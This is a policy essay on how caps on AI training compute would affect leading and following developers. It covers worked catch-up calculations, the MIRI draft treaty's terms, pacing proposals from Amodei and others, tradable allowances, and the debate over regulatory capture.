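The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper attributes the drop to algorithmic progress and to better chips, whose speed per dollar has doubled about every two years. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), algorithmic progress alone cuts the compute needed to a third each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

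Pilz and colleagues combine the two causes in one formula, p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer invests, f_h converts it into FLOP, and f_a converts the FLOP into the model's performance, p. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. A developer with a fixed budget also gets a better model each year, which the paper calls the performance effect.

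They illustrate the result with a rich company, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with a particular useful ability. As training costs fall, the rich company gets there first, then the mid-sized company, then the individual. By the time the individual can build such a model, the rich company has used the same savings to build a much better one. Cheaper training eventually spreads every ability, but it does not in itself remove the leader's advantage.

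A ceiling on performance can narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a rich developer can buy almost no further improvement while poorer ones catch up. A legal cap is similar, but it limits computation rather than performance. Once a developer's runs reach the cap, better chips make them cheaper but no larger, and only better methods improve the model. Developers below the cap still gain from both. A cap could therefore narrow the gap by reducing the leaders' performance gains while followers continue to gain access to existing capabilities.

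### A worked example

How much the gap narrows depends on where the cap sits. Take a leader whose largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the estimate for Grok 4, and a follower whose largest run used 5 × 10^25. A tenfold gap is realistic: Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1. Let runs grow fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. A developer that has to increase its run by a factor R then needs log R / log 5 years. The calculation also assumes that:

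- both developers have the same methods, so only the size of the run separates them;
- the follower can pay for fivefold growth, and get the chips, until it reaches the cap;
- the cap starts today without notice, covers everyone, and nobody cheats;
- nobody improves an old model through post-training, steals one, or trains a new model on its answers;
- everyone may go on using the models they already have;
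- better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by the same factor every year, whatever the size of the run.

| Rule | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | Runs grow fivefold a year | Stays at a tenth of the leader's size |
| Cap at 5 × 10^26 | Stays where it is | Draws level after about 1.4 years |
| Cap at 10^27 | Reaches the cap after about 5 months | Reaches the cap after about 1.9 years |
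| Cap at 10^24 | Keeps a model 500 times the size of the cap | Matches that model after about 5.7 years if methods improve threefold a year, 3.5 years if sixfold, never if research on methods also stops |

Without a cap, the follower's training runs reach the present size of the leader's in 1.4 years, but by then the leader's runs are ten times larger. A cap at 5 × 10^26 holds the leader's runs at their present size, so the follower catches up in 1.4 years. A cap at 10^27 lets the leader double the size of its runs once more, and the follower needs another five months to catch up.

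The assumption about the follower's spending is fragile, because investors may well put in less money once a follower can at best match the leader. If the follower's runs grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would need 2.5 years to reach the size of the leader's present runs.

A cap at 10^24 works differently because both developers already have larger models. The leader's model used 500 times as much computation as the cap allows, so a new model could match it only through better methods. The follower's existing model used 50 times the cap. If methods improve threefold a year, that model would remain the follower's best for about 3.6 years. The gap between the two companies would stay tenfold until then and close over the next two years. A newcomer with no existing model would start 500-fold behind the leader.

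Even a generous cap could preserve a leader's advantage if it came late. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest model a year later used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 2.5 times the compute that others could lawfully use under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. If better methods improved training efficiency threefold a year, others would need about ten months to make up the difference.

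### Would better methods keep coming?

Under a low cap, a follower can catch up only through algorithmic progress, and estimates of its pace vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of threefold a year for pre-training and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole development process. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. The 500-fold gap would close in 2.7 years at tenfold a year, and in 1.5 years at sixtyfold. If governments lowered a cap exactly in step with this progress, the best model anyone could lawfully train would never improve, and a leader's old model would stay ahead permanently.

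Research on methods needs computation too, so a cap might slow it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that went into the open-weight models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. Where the original papers gave enough detail, Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimated the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but such methods can still need a lot of hardware to test. ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

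Barnett then counted how many of these innovations would have been possible under various caps. Limiting researchers to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on each run would have ruled out fewer still, because it is far higher than his FLOP limit and doesn't restrict a researcher's total computation in a given period, as his does.

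The study's weaknesses could lead it to understate or overstate how much a cap would slow innovation. Papers report the experiments that worked, so developing the methods took more computation than the study counted. The list also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed developers, who often work at the largest scale. On the other hand, researchers with less computation would use it more carefully and might turn to methods that suit small runs. Barnett also found that the computation used to develop new methods was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028, and he accepts that caps at those levels may then slow progress.

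Counting innovations gives each one equal weight, but some are much more valuable than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the important improvements on small models and measured how much computation each one saved. They attribute 72% of the progress they could account for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Transformer used 25,000 times less computation than the strictest proposed cap allows for one run, so any of the proposed caps would have permitted them.

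In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that it would need about 350 times less at the scale of 2023 models. A researcher confined to small runs might therefore invent the next such method and not see how good it is, so they think limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Both they and Barnett could be right, because his evidence concerns the computation needed to invent a method, while theirs concerns the computation needed to recognise its value and use it. However, their extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude, and the exact figures are sensitive to how the LSTM scales.

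Cunningham and colleagues report this group's estimates for pre-training as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The 500-fold gap would take about 15 years to close at the first rate and nearly 7 at the second. A run of 10^24 FLOP is far larger than the experiments, so 7 years is probably the better guide. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case where capability equals min(A, T) × T, with A the quality of the methods and T the training computation. Better methods then help only until A reaches T, so a follower under a low cap might never match a model from before the cap.

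Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because developers kept making runs larger, and a cap would give them a reason to look for other methods. The available data do not settle whether the pace of algorithmic progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress partly by finding later models that match earlier ones with less computation, but it has too few starting models of different sizes to test this.

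The pace of improvement in methods also depends on research effort. In the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, methods improved about threefold a year while research staff and chips also grew about threefold. If a cap discouraged investment and research effort grew only 50% a year, their model implies that methods would eventually improve at about that rate too. Covering the 500-fold gap would then again take about 15 years.

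### What the example leaves out

Developers do not share all their methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates the effect of training computation on performance from the effects of progress across the field and each developer's own efficiency. It uses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of exam-style questions. At the frontier, computation explains 80% to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times more efficient than others.

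Differences in computation have mostly decided who leads. A cap that held every developer to the same amount would remove those differences, and private methods would matter more. This would not necessarily favour today's leaders. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft is the most efficient developer, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last part of the period they studied. But these results come from one test, which is weak evidence for ranking companies because a developer can do well on it by tuning its models for that kind of question.

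Leaders would also keep their data and their customers. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company with the best early model can build it into products people already use, as Google did when it added its chatbot to search and office software. They add that the company may keep those users after rivals have matched its quality, and warn that exclusive high-quality data could shift the advantage considerably. Revenue from customers pays for more data and chips, so these advantages reinforce one another.

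The most important omission is probably the computation that a cap on single training runs need not limit, such as small experiments and serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If training runs were capped at the leaders' level, either Chinese company might in time train a model as large as Anthropic's. But Anthropic could run many more experiments to find the best use of the permitted compute, and serve many more customers.

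Followers can also use distillation, which the example ignores. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the computation needed severalfold. A threefold reduction would shorten the follower's 1.4 years in the example to about nine months, but it would help less against a 500-fold gap. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, a distilled version nearly as large scored 73%, and one about 25 times smaller scored 29%. Epoch AI doubts that a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original could keep its broad abilities.

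### Leads in a world without a cap

Without a cap, the follower in the example always has a tenth of the leader's computation. If everyone's methods also improve threefold a year, the follower matches the leader's present model in about ten months and stays that far behind. Actual lags have been shorter, at four to six months for the open-weight and Chinese models described earlier, probably because of copying and distillation.

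Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can fully make up the difference through better methods. It sees no reason to expect them to invent such methods faster than the leaders, who have more compute for experiments and pay higher salaries. Followers can copy inventions, and academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But a new training run takes months, and leaders can copy followers too.

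In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap between American and Chinese models on its capability index had changed little over time, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. It thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years because of American export controls on chips and the scale of American data-center construction. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. The lead of closed models over open-weight ones probably grew during the year.

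*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, projected that followers would be further behind than they have been so far. It forecast that rising costs might leave a handful of companies at the frontier, while the cost of any given capability fell about a thousandfold in five years. Developers without access to better chips would be two to three years behind. The projection assumed fully effective export controls, but Chinese developers have also smuggled chips and rented them through cloud services.

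Over a longer period, the answer depends on which ability is measured. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer whose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. The gap in their models' prediction error grows at first and then shrinks, because returns to extra computation diminish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between such developers eventually disappears. If it has no limit, the gap disappears only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, a very slow rate, where C is the training computation.

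In their example, one software engineer wants a model to complete tasks of a fixed length correctly. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so cheap models will eventually serve this engineer as well as expensive ones. Another engineer wants the model to handle ever longer tasks, and for this purpose the better-funded model's lead keeps growing. Similarly, any cheap phone can now beat a world chess champion, although the best chess programs may keep improving against each other.

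A cap would therefore make little lasting difference where performance has a natural limit, since followers would reach it anyway. It would matter most for open-ended abilities, where leaders could otherwise keep their advantage indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues assume that better methods reach everyone, at least slowly. They also acknowledge that leads can widen for a long time before they shrink, and that even a tiny lead can be decisive where the best model wins everything, as with some contracts.

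### AI that speeds up AI research

The assumption of shared progress is weakest if the leaders' own models do much of the research. A leader could then improve its methods faster than anyone else, and use the resulting better models to speed up its research further. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with only slightly better technology could end up with far more capable systems. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the leaders' gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow over the next few years.

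Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI progress would sustain itself, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more researchers or training compute. This matters for a cap, which fixes the compute of each run. They estimate that self-sustaining progress would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude models made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is an overestimate. But they also find that the effect is getting stronger, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

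A cap at the leaders' level would not prevent the leaders from using their models in this way, but it would reduce the harm to followers. Suppose the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and stay secret, while the follower's improve threefold. Without a cap, the gap in computation, adjusted for the quality of methods, starts at tenfold and doubles every year. With a cap at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the follower reaches the same size of run after 1.4 years and is then behind by a factor of 2.7, entirely because of its methods. The gap returns to tenfold about 3.3 years from the start, when it would have been a hundredfold without the cap.

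## Which terms of a cap decide who gains from it?

In the example of a leader and a follower, the same fixed cap applied to everybody, and both companies could keep their old models. Negotiators could change each of these terms, and some changes would matter more to a follower than the size of the cap does. The MIRI draft treaty shows this best, because Scher and colleagues wrote fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

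### Models that already exist

A cap on new training leaves open what happens to models already above it. Their owners could keep improving them, keep them unchanged, retire them or share them.

Scher and colleagues would keep pre-agreement models almost unchanged. Their Article II treats all further training of such a model as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. That is one five-thousandth of the original run for a leader whose model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and about a fortieth for DeepSeek-R1. But the limit applies to each run, and the article has no rule for counting successive runs together. A developer could perhaps improve an old model through a series of permitted runs, and the owner of the best model would gain most from that. Negotiators would probably want to limit the total across runs.

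The draft allows models trained before the agreement because it is too late to ban them. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed by mid-2025, many with public weights. They concluded that governments could prevent large modifications to these models but could not stop people using them. This helps followers, because a company with no large model of its own could download the best open-weight model from before the agreement, however far above the cap it was, and adapt it.

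Under Article XIII of the draft, states that join get no access to closed models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft would therefore largely freeze the gap between the best closed model and the best open one on the day it took effect. If it had taken effect in November 2026, the 19-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index would have lasted, except for whatever small amounts of post-training could change.

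Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan, but the plan could still entrench American companies. The United States would give up the larger lead that its spending on data centers might bring, while its companies would keep the lead they already had.

Retiring models above the cap would treat followers best, and arms control has precedents for it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required Washington and Moscow to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Inspectors would struggle to rule out hidden copies of a model, but they could more easily check that a company had stopped selling it, because serving millions of people takes a large data center, and they would already be watching those. An end-of-service date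 would remove much of the leaders' commercial advantage even if a few copies survived, though it would do little about secret use by a government.

Forcing owners to share their models would close the gap faster than retiring them would. But it would put the strongest existing systems in many more hands, which conflicts with the safety reasons for wanting a treaty. This objection is weaker if the existing models are fairly harmless, as MIRI's researchers believed the 2025 models were.

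### A fixed number or a line that moves

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. Hundreds of companies, universities and governments could afford the largest run allowed under a cap that low, so funding would no longer determine who trains the best new model, whereas it still would under a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

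A fixed compute threshold affects different developers over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with the 33 on Epoch AI's list. In 2023 a threshold at 10^25 affected a handful of leaders. The forecast assumes no cap, but it suggests that by 2028 most developers reaching that threshold would probably be followers that had only just become able to afford a run of that size. A reporting threshold would mean more paperwork for these smaller companies, while a cap would prevent dozens of them from training models they would otherwise have trained.

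Regulators could tie a reporting threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model within a tenth of it, so that the reporting duties always fall on a few developers. A cap cannot be set this way because it limits how large the largest run can be.

Governments could also lower the cap as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To hold capability constant for two years, a cap of 10^24 would have to drop to about 10^23, and the threshold for monitoring clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two. A rule written for data centers would then cover small laboratories and some enthusiasts, and MIRI proposes restricting research on training methods largely to avoid this. Both lowering the cap and restricting research would take away the follower's main lawful way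 to reach the level of the old models.

Raising the line would suit followers better, depending on how fast it rose. The follower in the earlier example, whose runs grew fivefold a year, reached a fixed line in 1.4 years. It would need about 2.5 years if the line doubled every year and 4.5 years if the line tripled. If the line rose fivefold a year, the follower would never reach it. The leader would be at the line throughout, ready to use each increase the day it took effect.

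Who gains also depends on who can change the thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may change them immediately where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Developers in other countries would be bound by the result. The MIRI researchers say they are open to other numbers. They chose 10^24 because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and they argue that this uncertainty is a reason to stop well short of the danger. Their main aim, however, is to let the world have the most capable models that do not add much to the risk of catastrophe. Less cautious negotiators with the same aim would choose a higher threshold, which would be better for followers that have money. A higher threshold would also be easier to enforce, since a run using 100,000 chips is much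 more noticeable than one using 1,000.

### A limit for everyone or only for the leaders

A cap set at the size of the leaders' largest training runs binds only the leaders at first, because nobody else can reach it. Whether a rule covers everybody matters when the cap is lower or the rule restricts something other than the size of a run.

The MIRI draft covers everyone, but its procedures would burden some developers more than others. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit all the training code and give officials supervised access to the data. The run could begin only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had both approved it in writing, and either could demand changes. The technical body would then pass information about the run to the American and Chinese governments. An American or Chinese company would be checked by a rival country that has to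 accept the same checks. A company in India or France would open its work to two foreign powers, and its own government would have no equivalent right over theirs. In return, only the members of the Executive Council would pay for the technical body.

By contrast, Amodei wants a law that would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report. Lawfare also describes him as having repeatedly asked legislators to spare companies that are not at the frontier. One of his five principles is a "speed limit" on AI that builds AI. A frontier company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to the newsletter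 writer Michael Parekh in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

If a leader produced a much better model every six months, the wait would keep each new model out of the leader's own research for two to three months. A follower would face no wait, but it would not have the better model either. That delay is not trivial compared with the leads developers hold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

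*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of August 2026 proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a stricter rule of the same kind. Companies could use a model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work. A Chinese or European developer outside the rule might buy access to a stronger research assistant than the American leader was allowed to use itself. Few rules for leaders could help followers more, but leaders would probably respond by restricting who can buy access.

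Leaders-only limits let a rival state among the followers catch up, though perhaps more slowly than its current lag suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to close that gap if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. On that view, a leader that slows down also slows the developers that copy it. These figures are judgements, not measurements, and the one-year figure would be too long if Chinese laboratories depend less on American work than the group assumes.

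### Computation or capability

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and argued that a coordinated version would give developers time for safety work without them losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. He was therefore not trying to change who leads the field. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) describes two methods that Amodei suggested in that September essay. Governments could limit the computation that companies spend on capabilities research, or they could block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

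The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and makes pacing the last of five principles for legislation. Parekh and Diario TI both report that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds set by a qualified agency. According to Parekh, he prefers them because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computation only slows it down. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds.

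A cap on single training runs leaves out experiments, which make up most of the leaders' research computing. A limit on all the computation a company spends on capabilities research would cover them. If that limit were the same number of FLOP for every company, it would remove the leaders' largest remaining advantage over followers, but a limit set as a percentage of each company's computing would not. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies devote at least 70% of their computing to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Under that plan, a company with ten times as many chips would still have ten times as much computing for capabilities research. A newcomer with few customers might also struggle to fill its 70% and have to leave chips idle.

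The published safety research would help followers, however. Companies would have to release nearly all the code and results from that computing, so a leader that used the computing to improve capabilities would share the gains with its competitors. Under an international agreement, the group would go further and make all AI research public.

Unlike a cap on computation, a capability threshold sets no fixed ceiling, so a leader that satisfies the agency can keep going and widen the gap. A follower that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computation still needs the same safeguards, so its efficiency gives it no advantage under the rule. Those safeguards cost roughly as much for a small company as for a large one. Leaders also have a head start in meeting them, since an agency will probably base its standard of adequacy on what the leaders do. But a follower well below the threshold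 could train however it liked, and a safe follower could in principle overtake a careless leader, which no cap on computation allows.

Who gains from a cap depends heavily on the agency that enforces it. The AI Futures Project prefers safety assessments in principle but warns that a malicious government could use them against a company it disliked, because the verdict depends on judgement. A rule about shares of computation applies to every frontier company alike, and a breach is easier to prove. Companies would also press assessors to find their models safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that xAI, Meta or Anthropic could not game. A rich company can also pay for the expertise to produce a convincing report.

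Another difficulty is predicting how dangerous a model will be. MIRI's main reason for using FLOP is that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, asked for a power to block the deployment of dangerous models, which an agency can use after testing them. In November Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a training run inside a company. To block a run before it starts, the agency would have to infer the danger from the planned computation and from earlier models, and the rule would begin to resemble a cap with exceptions. Testing partly trained models would avoid this, but the agency would then be stopping runs on which companies had already spent a great deal.

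A risk limit could also keep newcomers out without any favouritism. The AI Futures Project illustrates its proposal with three frontier companies, each allowed about a 1% chance a month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. The total risk over the dangerous period would be roughly 40%, which the project acknowledges is enormously high. If three more companies reached the frontier, a regulator aiming for the same total would have to halve each company's allowance or refuse the newcomers, and the incumbents would have a strong reason to argue for refusal.

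### Research and exemptions

Besides research on training methods, Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts advances in making AI chips and designing more efficient ones. A country whose chip industry is behind would need chip research to catch up, and the article does not settle whether rediscovering what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC already does would count as an advance. Buying chip-making equipment would not be easy either, because those sales need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, while sales of chips between members carry a presumption of approval.

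For runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft does not specify whether a technique must be published before it can be approved. If publication is required, followers could use methods that leaders now keep private. If a company can have a secret method approved for its own use, the list would protect that secret for as long as the ban on new research lasted. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, so the publication rule could matter as much to a follower as a change in the cap.

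Under the draft, the technical body may authorise activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP, and Article VIII leaves research on specific applications unrestricted. Followers that want products in one field would therefore lose little. But either the United States or China could veto an exception, including one that a competitor's industry needed.

The MIRI draft gives governments no formal exemption, but its Article VII would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that some states may see this as unfair. Lighter inspection would benefit states with large classified data centers most, since little can be hidden at a site with few chips. A full military exemption would be worse for followers, because it would move frontier development into the laboratories of the few governments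 that can pay for it.

### Tradable allowances

None of the proposals described so far would let developers trade the right to train, although governments use trading to limit pollution. Under a trading scheme, governments would set a yearly total for training computation, divide it into allowances and let holders sell those they did not need. Without a separate cap on each run, a company could buy enough allowances for one very large run. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous models would therefore still need that cap, and trading would only affect how many runs each developer did below it.

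Who gained from a cap would depend on how allowances were first divided. If developers received them in proportion to their present computing, OpenAI, with an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, would receive that share free. Rivals that wanted more would have to buy from it or from one another. An auction would raise public money but favour the richest bidders. If the 193 members of the United Nations received equal amounts, OpenAI would need to buy the allowances of between 19 and 29 states to keep its share. The leaders might well do most of the training in all three cases, since they can pay the most, but under equal division they would have to pay latecomers for the allowances.

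Leading states tend to prefer that a cap be divided according to existing strength. The 1922 naval treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3 and did not let them trade allowances. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

### Review, expiry and exit

MIRI's agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and controls on misuse were strong. They add that governments may also want progress on issues such as unemployment and the concentration of power. A review conference open to all members would meet every three years. Members, including latecomers, could recommend amendments. The Executive Council would have to consider these, but only it could adopt them, and it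 would be free to refuse.

A state would be worse off leaving than staying. It would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could be sabotaged or attacked if other states had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Members would in most cases deny AI chips to states that never joined, though those states could still rent monitored chips in member states through the cloud. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also cut off that access, along with access to AI models.

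An expiry date could protect against a permanent freeze, but it would favor whoever owns the most chips when the cap ends. While a cap on training is in force, companies can keep buying chips to serve customers. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left over from an agreement could produce a very fast burst of progress when it ends. American companies would probably own the most chips and so lead that burst. In an earlier plan, the group proposed addressing this with a mechanism for the mutual destruction of computing power. The MIRI draft instead lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, leaving room for replacements and a modest expansion. This would make the burst smaller, but it would also tend to preserve the existing distribution of chips.

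A follower therefore does best with a cap that is set near the frontier, lasts long enough for the follower to reach the cap, and gives the follower some say over what comes next.

The table shows the likely effect of each choice. Non-participants are states or companies that the rule does not cover, whether they refused it or were never asked. The entries assume that the rule works as written for everyone else.

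| Design choice | Leader | Follower | Non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old models kept, with free post-training | Extends its lead | Has only open-weight models to improve | Can improve open-weight models |
| Old models kept, little post-training (MIRI) | Keeps the lead it had on the first day | Can adapt the best open-weight model slightly | Can overtake if it gets enough chips |
| Old models retired | Loses its main advantage | Starts almost level | Gains most, as it keeps its models |
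| Fixed cap at the frontier | Cannot make larger runs | Catches up in size of run | Can pass everyone |
| Fixed cap far below the frontier | Keeps its old model for years | Can afford the largest lawful run | Can pass everyone, and is harder to detect |
| Cap that falls as methods improve | Keeps its old model ahead | Never matches it lawfully | Gains from the better methods |
| Cap that rises | Uses each increase first | Catches up if its runs grow faster than the cap | Can move earlier |
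| Limits on leaders only | Loses some months | Gains until it reaches the line | Gains, though less if it depends on copying |
| Same percentage of computing for research | Keeps its advantage in chips | Stays in proportion, and may lack customers | Gains if it has many chips |
| Capability threshold with safeguards | Continues if the agency approves | Is free below the line, then needs costly safeguards | Can skip the safeguards |
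| Limits on research | Keeps its old models, and perhaps its secret methods | Loses its main way to catch up | Can keep researching, with few chips |
| Lighter inspection of military sites | Gains if its government has large classified data centers | Gains little | Not affected |
| Allowances based on past use | Receives most of them free | Has to buy | Needs none |
| Equal allowances for each state | Has to buy | Can sell or use them | Has none to sell |
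| Expiry date, chip purchases unrestricted | Has the most chips when the cap ends | Gains if it has time to catch up first | Loses its head start when the cap ends |
| No expiry, changes only by the leading states | Controls the terms | Can only make recommendations | Faces pressure to join, without a say |

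## Is the charge of regulatory capture sound?

Some of the companies that a cap would bind have asked governments to limit AI in 2026. Critics conclude that the limits would serve these companies, and call this regulatory capture. The charge is stronger against rules that cost every developer about the same to obey, such as mandatory audits, because a large company can easily absorb the expense. It is weaker against a simple cap on the size of training runs, which at first costs nothing to a company that could not afford a run above the cap anyway. Most of the public argument concerns the leaders' motives, which do little to show whether the charge is sound.

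### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in 1971, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. A government can subsidise an industry, keep newcomers out, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler argued that industries therefore seek regulation and usually get it on terms that suit them. A few firms each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they organise to win it. The customers who pay for it each lose too little to fight back, and some of the rivals it keeps out do not exist yet. He tested the theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks threatened the railways more.

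Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, added in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that two groups can favor the same law without cooperating or sharing a motive. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which gave bootleggers, who sold it illegally, a day without lawful competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies the phrase to the leaders' proposals for slower AI development.

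People who make the charge against AI companies usually run three claims together:

- the leaders want the rules for commercial reasons;
- the rules would favour the leaders;
- the rules are therefore bad.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks the motive is partly commercial but says he would support a slowdown anyway. A rule can also favour the leaders and still be worth having. When the United States banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from 1971, manufacturers no longer had to match one another's commercials, and new brands lost the quickest way to reach smokers. Few people would repeal the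 ban for that reason. Conversely, a cap that held everyone back equally would favour nobody, but it would still be a bad rule if it prevented no danger.

### From licences to pacing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A few weeks later the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, applied Yandle's term "bootleggers" to chief executives who wanted such barriers. That summer Amodei asked senators for a "testing and auditing regime", according to The American Conservative. The complaint at this stage was about needing permission to enter the market.

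By 2026 the leading developers were asking for mandatory testing and slower progress, and the charge changed in response. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only companies as rich as Anthropic could pay for the independent testing Amodei wanted. In August Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker attacked Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange on X that followed. Sacks accused Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, and compared the resulting agency to the DMV, the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. The quarrel was also about whether Amodei had once said that Anthropic might end up as the world's only private company. Baker had heard of the remark second-hand and Anthropic denied it, so the alleged remark neither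 proves nor disproves the charge.

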